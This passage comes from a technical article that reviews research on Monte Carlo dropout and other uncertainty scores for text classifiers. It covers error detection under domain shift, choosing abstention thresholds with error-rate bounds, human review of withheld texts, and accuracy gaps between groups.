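| Newsgroup topics | 433.4 | 436.3 | 383.2 |
| Amazon star ratings | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

On newsgroups, the hybrid was about 12% better than either part alone. On ParaDetox, almost all the improvement came from distance. On Amazon ratings, distance alone was a third worse than the softmax response, probably because most errors there were confusions between neighbouring ratings rather than mistakes on unusual reviews. The balance between the two parts, α, has to be tuned for each task; in the plotted runs it was 0.9 for Amazon and 0.3 for Jigsaw.

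The 2023 experiments did not include MC dropout, but two later studies compared it with the hybrid. In Khallaf and Sharoff's tests, the hybrid had a higher AUROC than predictive entropy on English (0.73 against 0.65), French (0.76 against 0.62) and Arabic (0.67 against 0.63). In the medical study, however, one of the hybrids, with a distance measure less sensitive to outliers, beat the sampled maximum probability on only four of the seven single-label datasets and lost on three. Many of the gaps were within the variation between training runs. On the anxiety descriptions, this hybrid still did worse than random, at −0.20, while the ordinary distance scored 0.11.

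Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that no method in the medical study can guarantee high uncertainty on an error, and that tuning a hybrid requires labelled validation texts. In 2023 they also found little gain on some datasets and blamed differences between the training and test texts. As evidence, they used a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it reached an F1 of 0.75 on Amazon. Such differences may limit the gain, but this score is weak evidence that they do. Calling every review a test review would score about 0.74, because the sampled training set had about 20,700 reviews and the test set 29,600.

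### Errors that mutual information can flag

Because mutual information ignores hesitation that all the passes share, abstaining by it would keep many of the correct answers on ambiguous texts, but also the errors on those texts. Since predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, each measure can flag different kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
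|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass is confident in the same wrong label | misses | misses | misses |
| Every pass hesitates between the same labels | flags | flags | misses |
| The passes are confident in different labels | flags | misses | flags |

None of these measures can flag the "cancel" message, because its predictive entropy is close to zero. Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, and neither can be negative, so both must be close to zero as well. Ranking by mutual information can still move a fairly confident error up the list when the passes differ slightly, because ambiguous texts move down. This helps only if enough errors are of this kind.

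Mutual information has seldom helped in practice. In Khallaf and Sharoff's tests, it had a slightly lower AUROC than predictive entropy on Arabic, English and French. On the anxiety descriptions, it scored −0.15, which is better than −0.28 but still worse than random. In the audio cough detector, it was near zero for both right and wrong answers. *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (2019), an image study, found that data uncertainty correlated with disagreement among people rating emotions (0.30), while model uncertainty had almost no correlation with it (−0.03).

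Training several networks separately may not solve the problem either, because networks that learn from the same messages can all learn that "cancel" means cancellation.

### Finding confident errors before deployment

It is useful to first plot entropy separately for right and wrong answers within each predicted label, because overall averages can hide a problem in one class. *Dealing with Disagreements* measured uncertainty as the variance of the predictions for individual annotators, which has a maximum of 0.25. Uncertainty averaged 0.170 on errors and 0.049 on correct answers. Among the errors, posts wrongly called hateful averaged 0.199, while hateful posts that the classifier missed averaged 0.141 and fell into two groups, one of them with low uncertainty. A threshold based on the overall averages would not flag the errors in that low-uncertainty group.

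The next step is to read the errors with the lowest entropy, perhaps 50 from each predicted label, and look for recurring words or phrases. An engineer can then test a suspected shortcut by editing the text. If changing "cancel" to "close" in "Please don't cancel my plan, just refund the second charge" corrects the label to billing, the word "cancel" probably caused the error. Adding training messages that use the word in other classes could weaken the shortcut, but running more dropout passes would not.

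Some of the errors on which the passes agree will turn out to be mistakes in the reference labels, so a sample is worth relabelling. Several people should label each text without seeing the classifier's answer or the original label. The sample should include apparent successes as well as apparent errors, because correcting only the errors would make the classifier look better than it is. Miok and colleagues suggest using dropout scores to reduce the work of relabelling, but choosing only high-entropy texts would miss confident errors and wrong labels on easy texts, so the sample should also include low-entropy texts.

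## Text from new domains and languages

A deployed classifier eventually receives text unlike its training data, such as when a company starts selling in Spain or a moderator applies a classifier trained on news comments to video captions. Accuracy usually falls on such text. Advocates of MC dropout expect it to be most useful here, because a single pass may still assign high probability to one class while the predictions from repeated dropout passes begin to diverge.

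### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

Spotting that a text is unfamiliar is a different task from spotting that its label is wrong. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 800 messages from existing customers and 60 of 200 messages from a new market. One score is 1 for every message from the new market and 0 for the rest. Another is 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one. With ties counted as half, their AUROCs on the two tasks are:

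| Score | Finding unfamiliar messages | Finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the new market | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1 for a wrong label | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Withholding every message from the new market would catch 60 errors but would also send 140 correctly labelled messages to people. If all the messages came from the new market, the first score would be 1 for every message, so it could not separate errors from correct answers.

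Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) make the same point about real classifiers in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They say that abstaining on every text a detector marks as unfamiliar is too conservative, because models answer a significant share of such texts correctly. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a related problem in a mental-health classifier that estimates uncertainty without dropout. Noise in the test data raised the classifier's uncertainty on both correct and wrong predictions.

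### Texts from a class missing in training

Some unfamiliar texts are certain to get a wrong label, because the right one is not on the list. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, give the example of a customer who asks to insure a hobby drone and receives an automatic offer of car insurance. To imitate this, they removed one class from the training data and measured how strongly each score correlated with whether a test text belonged to the missing class. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 and ten passes. In this table, a higher correlation is better:

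| Score | Tweets, "neutral" missing | Film reviews, rating 5 of 10 missing | Reuters news, "acquisitions" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass entropy | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.637 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.573 |
| Variance across passes | 0.073 | −0.005 | −0.003 |

Single-pass entropy did at least as well as predictive entropy on all three datasets, while variance across passes was almost useless on two of them. In another network, which learns to predict the noise in its own logits, the variance reached 0.46 on Reuters, still well below the 0.66 for that network's single-pass entropy.

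The correlations for tweets and reviews are weak. If half the tweets belonged to the missing class and entropy were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a correlation of 0.16 would correspond to an AUROC of only 0.59. But a score that is good at finding errors can also do poorly on this test. Even with all ten ratings in training, the classifier labelled only about 41% of the reviews correctly, so many familiar reviews should have high entropy too, which lowers the correlation.

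Van Landeghem and colleagues conclude that dropout understates uncertainty on new classes. Although averaging over noise normally lowers confidence, dropout raised the average top probability, for instance from 0.90 to 0.94 on Reuters with all classes in training. The likely cause is that the network keeps only the highest value of each feature across the text. If dropout comes before that step, as the paper's description suggests, a rate of 0.5 doubles the values that survive. A feature with values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 at three places in the text has a maximum of 1.0 without dropout, but its maximum averages 1.65 over the dropout passes. Larger features tend to give larger logits and so more confidence. BERT has no such step, so its predictive entropy may do better than the table suggests.

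The failure of variance is harder to attribute to the network's design. Training makes the masked versions of a network give similar predictions on the classes in the training data, but nothing in it makes their predictions differ on an unseen class. The same is true of networks trained separately on the same texts. In *LUMA* (2024), a benchmark of images, audio and text, model uncertainty from both MC dropout and deep ensembles detected unfamiliar items with an AUROC of about 0.5. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject with a benchmark that also covers classification across domains.

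### Simple and complex sentences

Khallaf and Sharoff tested whether uncertainty scores can identify wrong labels after a shift in the data. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on ReadMe++, a collection of texts graded on the European scale for language learners. Their version has about 6,200 texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They classed texts at level B1 or below as simple and those at C1 or C2 as complex, and left out B2 as borderline. They used five-fold cross-validation, with a dropout rate of 0.3 and 20 forward passes.

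On familiar text, dropout did not improve error detection. The table gives the AUROC and its standard deviation across folds:

| Language | Single-pass entropy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |
| English | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| French | 0.64 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.64 ± 0.14 |

On Hindi, predictive entropy reached 0.62, about the same as the single pass. All the gaps are smaller than the spread between folds. Withholding the most uncertain 10% of sentences raised macro-F1 by an average of 3.1 percentage points with either score.

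The shifted test sentences came from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and from the matching Wikipedia articles. English and French were familiar languages in a new domain, while Catalan and Spanish were new languages as well. Macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.72 on English and from 0.86 to 0.66 on French, and it was 0.63 on Catalan. The next table shows how many percentage points of macro-F1 the classifier gained by withholding the most uncertain sentences, with uncertainty measured either by single-pass entropy or by predictive entropy.

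| Encyclopedia text | 5% withheld | 10% withheld | 15% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 / 1.44 | 1.08 / 2.93 | 2.56 / 4.64 |
| French | 0.25 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.92 | 2.15 / 2.85 |
| Spanish | 0.89 / 0.99 | 1.72 / 2.09 | 2.64 / 2.98 |
| Catalan | −0.90 / 0.61 | −0.99 / 1.53 | −0.13 / 2.61 |

Dropout leads in every comparison on new text, mostly because single-pass entropy deteriorates more. With 10% of the English sentences withheld, the gain from dropout's predictive entropy was 2.9 points on both familiar and new text, while the gain from single-pass entropy fell from 3.2 to 1.1. On French, both gains shrank, dropout's from 3.0 to 1.9 and the single pass's from 3.0 to 1.0.

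The French and English leads are large compared with the variation between folds. At 10%, the standard deviations are about 0.2 points on French and below 0.9 on English. The Spanish lead is small enough to be noise.

On Catalan, abstaining by single-pass entropy made the results slightly worse. Of the 5% of sentences withheld, only 32% were misclassified, compared with roughly 36% of all Catalan sentences. With predictive entropy from dropout, 52% of the withheld sentences were misclassified. The samples are small, however. The Catalan percentages at this level are all multiples of 1/90, which implies 18 withheld sentences in each of the five folds, or 47 errors in total with dropout and 29 with single-pass entropy.

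A second Spanish test used Simplext, a set of news texts with versions simplified by hand. With 15% withheld, macro-F1 rose by 2.8 points with dropout and fell by 0.2 with the single pass. But the standard deviations were about 6 points, since the set has only 334 examples.

The labels probably lower every score on the encyclopedia text. A sentence apparently counted as complex if it came from Wikipedia and simple if it came from Vikidia. Wikipedia has plenty of simple sentences, and a classifier that confidently labels one of them simple would be marked wrong.

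### How far the abstract goes beyond the tables

Khallaf and Sharoff's tables support a narrower claim than their abstract, which credits dropout with "consistently strong performance across all languages", better calibration, stable thresholds and greater power to discriminate, even in adverse conditions. On familiar text, single-pass entropy had the higher AUROC in four of the five languages, and the softmax response was slightly better calibrated than the sampled maximum probability in Arabic, English and French. For shifted text, they report gains from abstention but no AUROC or calibration error. They also withheld a fixed share of each test set, so the experiment does not show whether a threshold chosen on familiar text would still work on shifted text.

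The body of the paper is more measured. It calls the single-pass scores surprisingly effective, finds no method clearly better on familiar text, and argues for dropout only on text from new domains and languages.

According to the appendix, rejecting the most uncertain 1% of predictions captures 58% of the errors. That cannot be right, because about 18% of predictions are wrong, so 1% of predictions can contain at most about one eighteenth of the errors. The 58% must be the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, and the appendix's wording makes the scores look far better than they are. This share is highest in Arabic, at 67%, but there it is based on three sentences per fold.

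### When every text is unusual

Khallaf and Sharoff's results for outlier detectors illustrate the difference between an unfamiliar text and a misclassified one. The isolation forest, one such detector, repeatedly splits the vectors of the training texts at random and gives a high score to a text that is isolated after few splits. On familiar text, it was among the best error detectors, with an AUROC of 0.73 on English and 0.78 on French. But on the encyclopedias, withholding the 15% of sentences with the highest scores lowered macro-F1 by 0.5 points on English and raised it by only 0.3 on French.

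The Mahalanobis distance did little better. It had beaten predictive entropy on familiar English, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.65, but on the English encyclopedia sentences it gained only 1.1 points with 15% of them withheld, against 4.6 for predictive entropy. Unusual sentences are rare in a familiar test set and fairly likely to be misclassified, but nearly every sentence in a new domain is somewhat unusual, so how unusual it is no longer helps much in predicting whether its label is right.

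The pattern has an exception on the Spanish encyclopedias, where a detector based on how densely the training texts are packed around each sentence gave the largest gain at 5% (1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for dropout). The same detector did worse than the single pass at 15% on both English and French.

### Pairs of texts and adversarial tests

Varshney and colleagues ran a broader comparison with BERT-base and 17 datasets. They trained the model on one dataset at a time, then tested it on text from the same source, text from other sources and adversarial text written or altered to exploit known weaknesses. QQP and MRPC are paraphrase tasks, and SNLI, MNLI and DNLI are three-label inference tasks. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) multiplied by 100, first for the softmax response and then for 30 dropout passes.

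| Training set | Familiar | Other sources | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 2.00 / 1.80 | 31.72 / 23.61 | 60.90 / 62.52 |
| MRPC | 6.13 / 5.35 | 40.46 / 38.21 | 63.88 / 65.62 |
| SNLI | 2.78 / 2.47 | 23.34 / 23.81 | 32.40 / 32.47 |
| MNLI | 5.47 / 4.92 | 16.48 / 16.18 | 28.39 / 29.18 |
| DNLI | 7.36 / 6.69 | 53.59 / 53.67 | 51.85 / 53.24 |

Dropout's advantage clearly grew from familiar text (first column) to new sources (second column) only for the classifier trained on QQP, where dropout cut the area by a quarter on new sources. If dropout were mainly a remedy for shift, the other classifiers should have shown the same pattern. On familiar text, dropout reduced the area by 9% to 13% for all five classifiers. On new sources, the three inference classifiers did not benefit, and their average area rose by 0.08. The paper's text calls this change an improvement, but its table shows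 the opposite. A sixth classifier, which picks out the answer to a question from a passage, improved from 46.7 to 44.4 on new sources.

The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from better accuracy rather than a better ranking.

Dropout did worse than the softmax response for all five classifiers on adversarial text. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to the masked networks, each so inaccurate on this text that combining them worsens the confidence estimate. The adversarial pairs for QQP and MRPC were made by scrambling words. "Did the bank sue the customer?" and "Did the customer sue the bank?" have the same words but different meanings. A classifier that judges by shared words will call them duplicates under almost any mask, as with the word "cancel" in the earlier example. Average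 error rates were above 60%, which is worse than random guessing on a task with two labels, and no threshold on either score would have made these classifiers usable.

A method that needs less computation than dropout sometimes did better. Varshney and colleagues trained a random forest, a small model made of many decision trees, to predict whether BERT's label was right. Its inputs were the lengths of the two texts, the class probabilities from a single pass and the predicted label. They trained it on labelled texts from the familiar source that BERT had not trained on. On new sources, it beat dropout for all three inference classifiers, most clearly for MNLI, where it scored 14.2 against dropout's 16.2 (lower is better). For QQP, it did much worse than dropout, scoring 31.1 against 23.6.

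### Noise as a substitute for new text

The results were more favourable to dropout when Holm and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of newsgroup posts. With dropout, the model's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy than with a single softmax pass. They infer that confidence from a single pass may be unreliable wherever accuracy is likely to be low.

This is evidence about calibration, but Holm and colleagues did not report whether the noisy posts with wrong labels had higher uncertainty than those with correct ones.

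Random noise is also a poor imitation of a new domain because it moves each post's embedding in a different random direction. A change of language or genre is more likely to move a whole group of texts in a similar direction, perhaps to a region where the classifier gives them all the same label with high confidence.

### What dropout gains after a shift

The claim that dropout is worth the extra computation mainly under shift rests largely on Khallaf and Sharoff's encyclopedia results, with some support from Varshney and colleagues' results on duplicate questions. The inference tasks, the adversarial tests and Van Landeghem and colleagues' novelty test are evidence against it, though the novelty test used a very different network. Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on "mainly", because they show the clearest gains on familiar text.

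Khallaf and Sharoff add that dropout helps most in lower-resource languages. Their Catalan results fit this claim, but on familiar Hindi text the extra gain was 0.7 points with 10% of predictions withheld, and each score had a standard deviation above one point. Ulmer and colleagues reduced the training data in three languages and found that pre-trained models and ensembles gave the best results overall. They did not single out dropout.

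Even where dropout clearly helps, most errors remain. Khallaf and Sharoff's figures for English encyclopedias work out as follows for 1,000 sentences, of which the classifier mislabels about 270 and withholds 150:

| Sentences withheld by | Errors caught | Error rate on the other 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40 | 27% |
| Single-pass entropy | 65 | 24% |
| Predictive entropy | 80 | 22% |

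Dropout catches 15 more errors than the single pass, but it takes 19,000 extra runs of the network and still misses about 190 errors. A team using the single pass could catch about as many errors as dropout does by reading roughly 35 more sentences, if errors were as common in those as in the first 150.

Abstention also recovers only part of the performance lost to the shift. Withholding the 15% of English sentences with the highest predictive entropy raises macro-F1 from 0.72 to about 0.77, still far below the 0.86 that the classifier reached on familiar English with nothing withheld. Labelling a few hundred sentences from the new source would show how far accuracy has fallen and whether dropout ranks the errors better there. Adding those sentences to the training data could then reduce the number of errors.

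## Choosing a threshold and sending texts to people

Entropy ranks texts from least to most doubtful, but a working system also needs a cut-off above which it withholds the label. The cut-off can come from a review budget or a target error rate.

An engineer can set the threshold to match how many messages people have time to read, without knowing any correct labels. If a support team can read 20% of its messages, the engineer computes the entropy of 1,000 recent messages and sets the threshold just below the 200 highest values. The share of new messages above the threshold will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%, provided the mix of messages stays the same. This method controls the workload, but it doesn't measure how many messages below the threshold have wrong labels.

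For a target error rate, the engineer needs labelled texts that the classifier did not train on, and follows four steps:

1. Compute the entropy of every held-out text, with the same network, dropout rate and number of passes as in service.
2. Sort the texts by entropy and compute the error rate below each possible threshold.
3. Choose the highest threshold that meets the target.
4. Measure the error rate and coverage on a separate set of labelled texts that played no part in the choice.

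The last step matters because the third step searches hundreds of possible thresholds and tends to pick one that, by chance, has fewer errors below it than it would on new texts.

### A bound on the error rate

Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, the observed error rate is only an estimate. Suppose the classifier answers 500 held-out texts and gets 10 wrong, an observed selective risk of 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turn such a count into a guarantee with an exact binomial bound. For k errors among n answered texts, the upper bound b solves

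Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, 10 errors in 500 give an upper bound of about 3.4%. If the true rate were higher than that, 10 or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

Strict error targets require a lot of labelled text. To guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with 500 answered texts, the engineer can allow at most 4 errors, an observed rate of 0.8%. A guarantee of 1% requires 299 answered texts with no errors. With 100 errors in 5,000 answered texts, the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound on the true rate is 2.4%.

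The method works with any confidence score. The bound still holds if the score is poor, but the system has to withhold more answers. In a test on images with ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used the softmax response as the confidence score and asked for an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier answered 85% of new images, with an error rate of 1.5% on those it answered. It also met the other five targets they tried.

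The guarantee assumes that the held-out texts and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. If a company sets its threshold on last year's messages and then enters a new market, the 3.4% no longer applies.

### Trying several thresholds

When an engineer tries several thresholds on the same texts, each bound has its own chance of failing. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of attempts by repeated halving. They start with a threshold at which the classifier answers about half of the labelled texts, then have it answer more if the bound meets the target and fewer if it does not. With 1,000 labelled texts this takes ten steps, and each step gets a tenth of the allowed failure probability, or 0.5% instead of 5%. For 10 errors in 500 answered texts, the bound on the error rate rises from 3.4% to 4.2%. Dividing the allowed failure probability among all 1,000 possible thresholds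 would raise the bound to 5.7%.

The proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the errors at one threshold to choose the next. The true confidence may therefore be somewhat lower than stated. It is safer to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled texts and compute the bound once on the other half. This avoids dividing the allowance but leaves fewer texts for each step.

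### Missed error targets in language models

A 2026 study by Phillips and colleagues shows how far a threshold can miss its target without a safety margin. It uses entropy computed from sampled answers instead of dropout. A language model answers the same question ten times with random word choices, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score, called semantic entropy, is the entropy of the group sizes. Among the dropout scores, vote entropy is the most similar to it.

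For each target error rate α, they chose the highest threshold whose observed error rate on held-out questions was at most α. They then measured the error rate R(α) on test questions. Target calibration error is the average miss over targets from 5% to 30%:

TCE = average of |R(α) − α|

If targets of 5%, 10% and 20% led to error rates of 12%, 14% and 21%, the misses would be 7, 4 and 1 percentage points, and the TCE would be 0.04. An error rate below the target also counts as a miss.

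Averaged over four models, semantic entropy had a TCE of 0.084 on general-knowledge questions, 0.109 on biomedical questions and 0.411 on harder medical questions. The last figure exaggerates the danger because, when a system abstained on every question, the researchers used its error rate without abstention. A system that gave no wrong answers could therefore still get a very bad score.

The system missed some errors because all ten answers to a question agreed but were wrong, which gave an entropy of zero. Many questions had zero entropy, and as with ties in vote entropy, no threshold can separate the wrong answers in this group from the right ones. The group's error rate therefore limits how low the system's error rate can go.

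The small calibration sets, with about 150 questions each, probably contributed too. If a threshold left 60 answers with 3 errors, the observed error rate would be 5%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 12%. Using a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's would have led to more abstention and fewer overshoots.

Phillips and colleagues recommend combining entropy with a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is correct. This often improved the ranking, but their full results on error targets are less favourable. Adding the classifier to semantic entropy lowered TCE in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to much larger models.

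### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold applies only to the score it was chosen for. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) used predictive entropy from 15 dropout passes to decide which four-option medical exam questions a classifier should leave to a clinician. The confidence score was 1 − H/ln 4, where H is the entropy, and the classifier answered when the score was at least 0.7, which means an entropy of at most 0.42 nats. The table shows the results of this threshold with PubMedBERT, an encoder trained on medical text.

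| Score | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 54.1% | 57.1% | 0.376 |
| Single pass, temperature scaling | 21.7% | 72.1% | 0.375 |
| MC dropout | 20.0% | 72.3% | 0.392 |
| MC dropout, temperature scaling | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.392 |

At a fixed cut-off, dropout with temperature scaling looks far better than the single pass because it answered fewer questions, which raised its accuracy. Its AURC (lower is better) shows no improvement in ranking, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. At nearly equal coverage, a single pass with temperature scaling and MC dropout without it were practically tied. Comparisons between scores should therefore use the same coverage. A new dropout rate or network requires a new threshold, just as a new temperature does.

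On a second exam dataset that the same classifier had not trained on, the cut-off for MC dropout let through 20.1% of the questions, almost the same share as before, but accuracy on them fell from 72.3% to 48.3%. With a single pass, coverage was unchanged at 54.1%, while accuracy fell from 57.1% to 43.7%. A team that monitored only the number of withheld questions would have missed this drop. Only fresh labels can reveal it, so reviewers should spend some of their time labelling a random sample of the texts that the classifier answers.

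### Texts near the threshold

With fresh random masks, the same text can get a different entropy each time, so the system may answer a text near the threshold on one run and withhold it on the next. Take a two-label classifier with a threshold of 0.527 nats, which corresponds to an averaged top probability of 0.78. Suppose a text's top probability averages 0.80 over very many passes, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from pass to pass. The system should answer this text, but would withhold it on about 26% of runs with 10 passes, 19% with 20 and 2% with 100.

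More passes narrow the band of affected texts but don't remove it. Even after 1,000 passes, a text exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of falling on either side. The averages that papers report can hide this. In the MedBayes-Lite tests, calibration and the rate of confident errors were stable from 10 passes onwards, but runs with the same error rate can withhold somewhat different sets of questions.

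Using the same masks for every text removes the variation completely. The faster variant of dropout that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested in 2022 reuses one set of masks in the final dropout layer. With dropout in every layer, storing masks is awkward because their size depends on the length of the text. The engineer can instead reset the random number generator to the same list of starting values before each text. Each text must then run alone or with a fixed amount of padding, because otherwise other texts in the batch could change its masks.

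Fixed dropout masks make decisions repeatable, which helps when a customer complains or an auditor asks why the system withheld a text. The decision on a borderline text is still just as arbitrary, because another set of masks might have put the text on the other side of the threshold. The engineer should also fix the masks before computing the bound on held-out texts, because trying several sets and keeping the one with the fewest errors would bring back the problem of multiple attempts.

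### What human review adds

The 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues is the best-known experiment on sending texts to people by dropout entropy. They sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics and ranked them by vote entropy over 100 passes. In their results table, macro-F1 rises from 0.774 with no posts withheld to 0.866 with 20% withheld and 0.904 with 30%. These figures do not support the claim in their introduction that giving 25% of the work to experts raises macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.92. The abstract reports a rise in accuracy from 0.78 to 0.92 with 30% withheld, which matches the table.

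Part of the confusion may arise because the table's scores cover only the posts that the classifier still answers. With 30% of posts withheld, the classifier gets 91.8% of the rest right. If experts got all the withheld posts right, the whole system would be right on 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.918 = 94% of posts. With 25% withheld, the same calculation gives about 92%, which may be where the figure in the introduction comes from.

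The experiment also added metric learning to the network's training. This adds a penalty that pulls the vectors of posts on the same topic together and pushes those of different topics at least a set distance apart. The table shows the effect of metric learning separately from that of the entropy score. The other dropout score is a baseline from the same study.

| Ranking score | Metric learning | Accuracy, none withheld | Accuracy on the rest, 30% withheld |
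|---|---|---|---|
| Other dropout score | no | 75.8% | 85.1% |
| Other dropout score | yes | 78.1% | 89.2% |
| Vote entropy | no | 76.0% | 88.8% |
| Vote entropy | yes | 78.1% | 91.8% |

Withholding posts by vote entropy accounts for most of the improvement, raising accuracy by 12.8 points without metric learning. Metric learning adds another 3.0 points, but 2.1 of those appear even when no posts are withheld, so it mainly improved the classifier and had little effect on how posts were ranked. Zhang and colleagues found that metric learning improved BERT only trivially.

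The study did not compare vote entropy with the softmax response, but it tested an equivalent baseline on film reviews, the variance of the final layer's outputs in a single pass. With two labels, this variance depends only on the difference between the two logits, so it ranks reviews exactly as the softmax response does. With 30% of the reviews withheld, accuracy was 95.5% using this variance and 95.6% using vote entropy without metric learning. The difference is about seven reviews out of 7,000, and vote entropy required 100 times as many passes.

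In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues simulated human review on the MRPC paraphrase pairs. When a perfect reviewer labelled the 20% of pairs that were most uncertain under dropout, the accuracy of the whole system rose from 88.4% to 96.0%. With the pairs ranked by softmax response instead, which takes a single pass, accuracy rose to 94.7%. Labelling a random 20% would have raised it to about 90.7%, so random review would account for about 2.3 points of the 7.6-point gain, single-pass ranking adds 4.0, and dropout adds the last 1.3.

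Those 1.3 points are about five pairs in a test set of roughly 400, and entropy does not account for all of them. The plotted dropout score was probability variance, and it came from a network trained with the penalty on confident errors, while the softmax baseline was trained without it. Training the softmax baseline with the same penalty removes most of the gap in AURC.

The 96.0% figure also overstates the classifier's own accuracy. The remaining errors make up 4.0% of all pairs, and all of them are among the 80% that nobody reviewed. The error rate on those pairs is therefore 4.0/0.80 = 5.0%. A service that promised at most 2% errors on automatic answers would need to send more pairs to reviewers.

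### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers get some labels wrong, and they get the hard texts. In the paraphrase experiment, the classifier's correct answers on unreviewed pairs make up 76% of the test set, so

system accuracy = 0.76 + 0.20 × reviewer accuracy

Reviewers who label 90% of the withheld pairs correctly would raise the system's overall accuracy to 94%, and those who label 80% correctly would raise it to 92%. Reviewers who label fewer than 62% correctly would make the results worse, because the classifier itself gets 62% of those pairs right. People who label 95% of ordinary texts correctly may do much worse on the withheld ones, because many of them are ambiguous.

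Reviewers who can see the classifier's label may accept it even when it is wrong, so they make different mistakes from reviewers who can't see it. If they corrected 80% of the errors in the texts they reviewed and changed no correct labels, the system's accuracy would be 88.4 + 0.8 × 7.6 = 94.5%.

Reviewers' mistakes also limit how many texts are worth sending. Using a version of the Mahalanobis distance, a single-pass score, the same study reports that with perfect labelling, accuracy was 95.2% after reviewing 20% of the pairs and 98.5% after 40%. The classifier was therefore wrong on about 3.3/20 = 16.5% of the second fifth, where reviewers with an error rate of 10% would still improve accuracy. It was wrong on only 2.5% of the remaining 60%, where the same reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed. A text is worth sending only if a person is more likely than the classifier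 to label it correctly, by a margin that justifies the cost of review. An engineer can estimate when this stops being true by having reviewers label some held-out texts from each range of entropy and comparing their labels with carefully checked ones.

### Gaps between groups

A threshold that lowers the average error rate can help some groups of texts less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on three image datasets and two text datasets, using BERT for the text. In each dataset, a misleading feature often occurs with a particular label, and they formed a group from each combination of feature and label. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the feature was a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", which classifiers tend to take as a sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, a dataset of reader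 comments on online articles, the feature was a mention of Christianity, which is more common in harmless comments than in toxic ones.

On MNLI, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CivilComments, average accuracy increased as the classifier abstained more, but worst-group accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The worst group there is typically toxic comments that mention Christianity, which make up less than 1% of the training comments.

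Jones and colleagues also compared the softmax response with a hypothetical rule that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. The softmax response did worse than this rule on the worst group. Errors in that group are disproportionately confident, so the threshold withholds too few of them.

Their analysis gives each answer a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold τ keeps right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong ones with margins of −τ or lower. They prove that if the margins are symmetric around their mean and meet a mild condition on their shape, which the normal distribution does, then abstaining more raises accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. Here are two groups with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1:

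| | Average margin 1 | Average margin −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 84% | 40% |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | 96% | 32% |
| Share still answered | 52% | 33% |

If the group with the lower margin is small, the average over all texts still improves, so you can see the harm only by looking at each group separately.

Dropout did not solve the problem. Jones and colleagues took each label from a single pass and ranked the answers by how little the probability of that label varied over ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. The dropout score showed the same pattern as the softmax response and did slightly worse overall. They did not test predictive entropy, but it would probably behave similarly, because a misleading word that makes the model confident in every pass also keeps predictive entropy low.

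Training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, helped more. With networks trained this way, abstaining generally raised accuracy in every group. The exceptions were two MNLI groups at very low coverage. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong reference label. Group DRO requires group labels for the training texts, which many datasets lack.

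Group labels on only the held-out texts are enough to detect the problem. Suppose 25 of the 500 answered texts in the earlier example, including 5 of the 10 errors, came from customers writing in a second language. The overall error rate is 2%, but for these customers it is 20%, with a 95% upper bound of nearly 40%. A guarantee on the average error rate does not protect them, and a separate guarantee for a group this small would need many more labelled texts from it.
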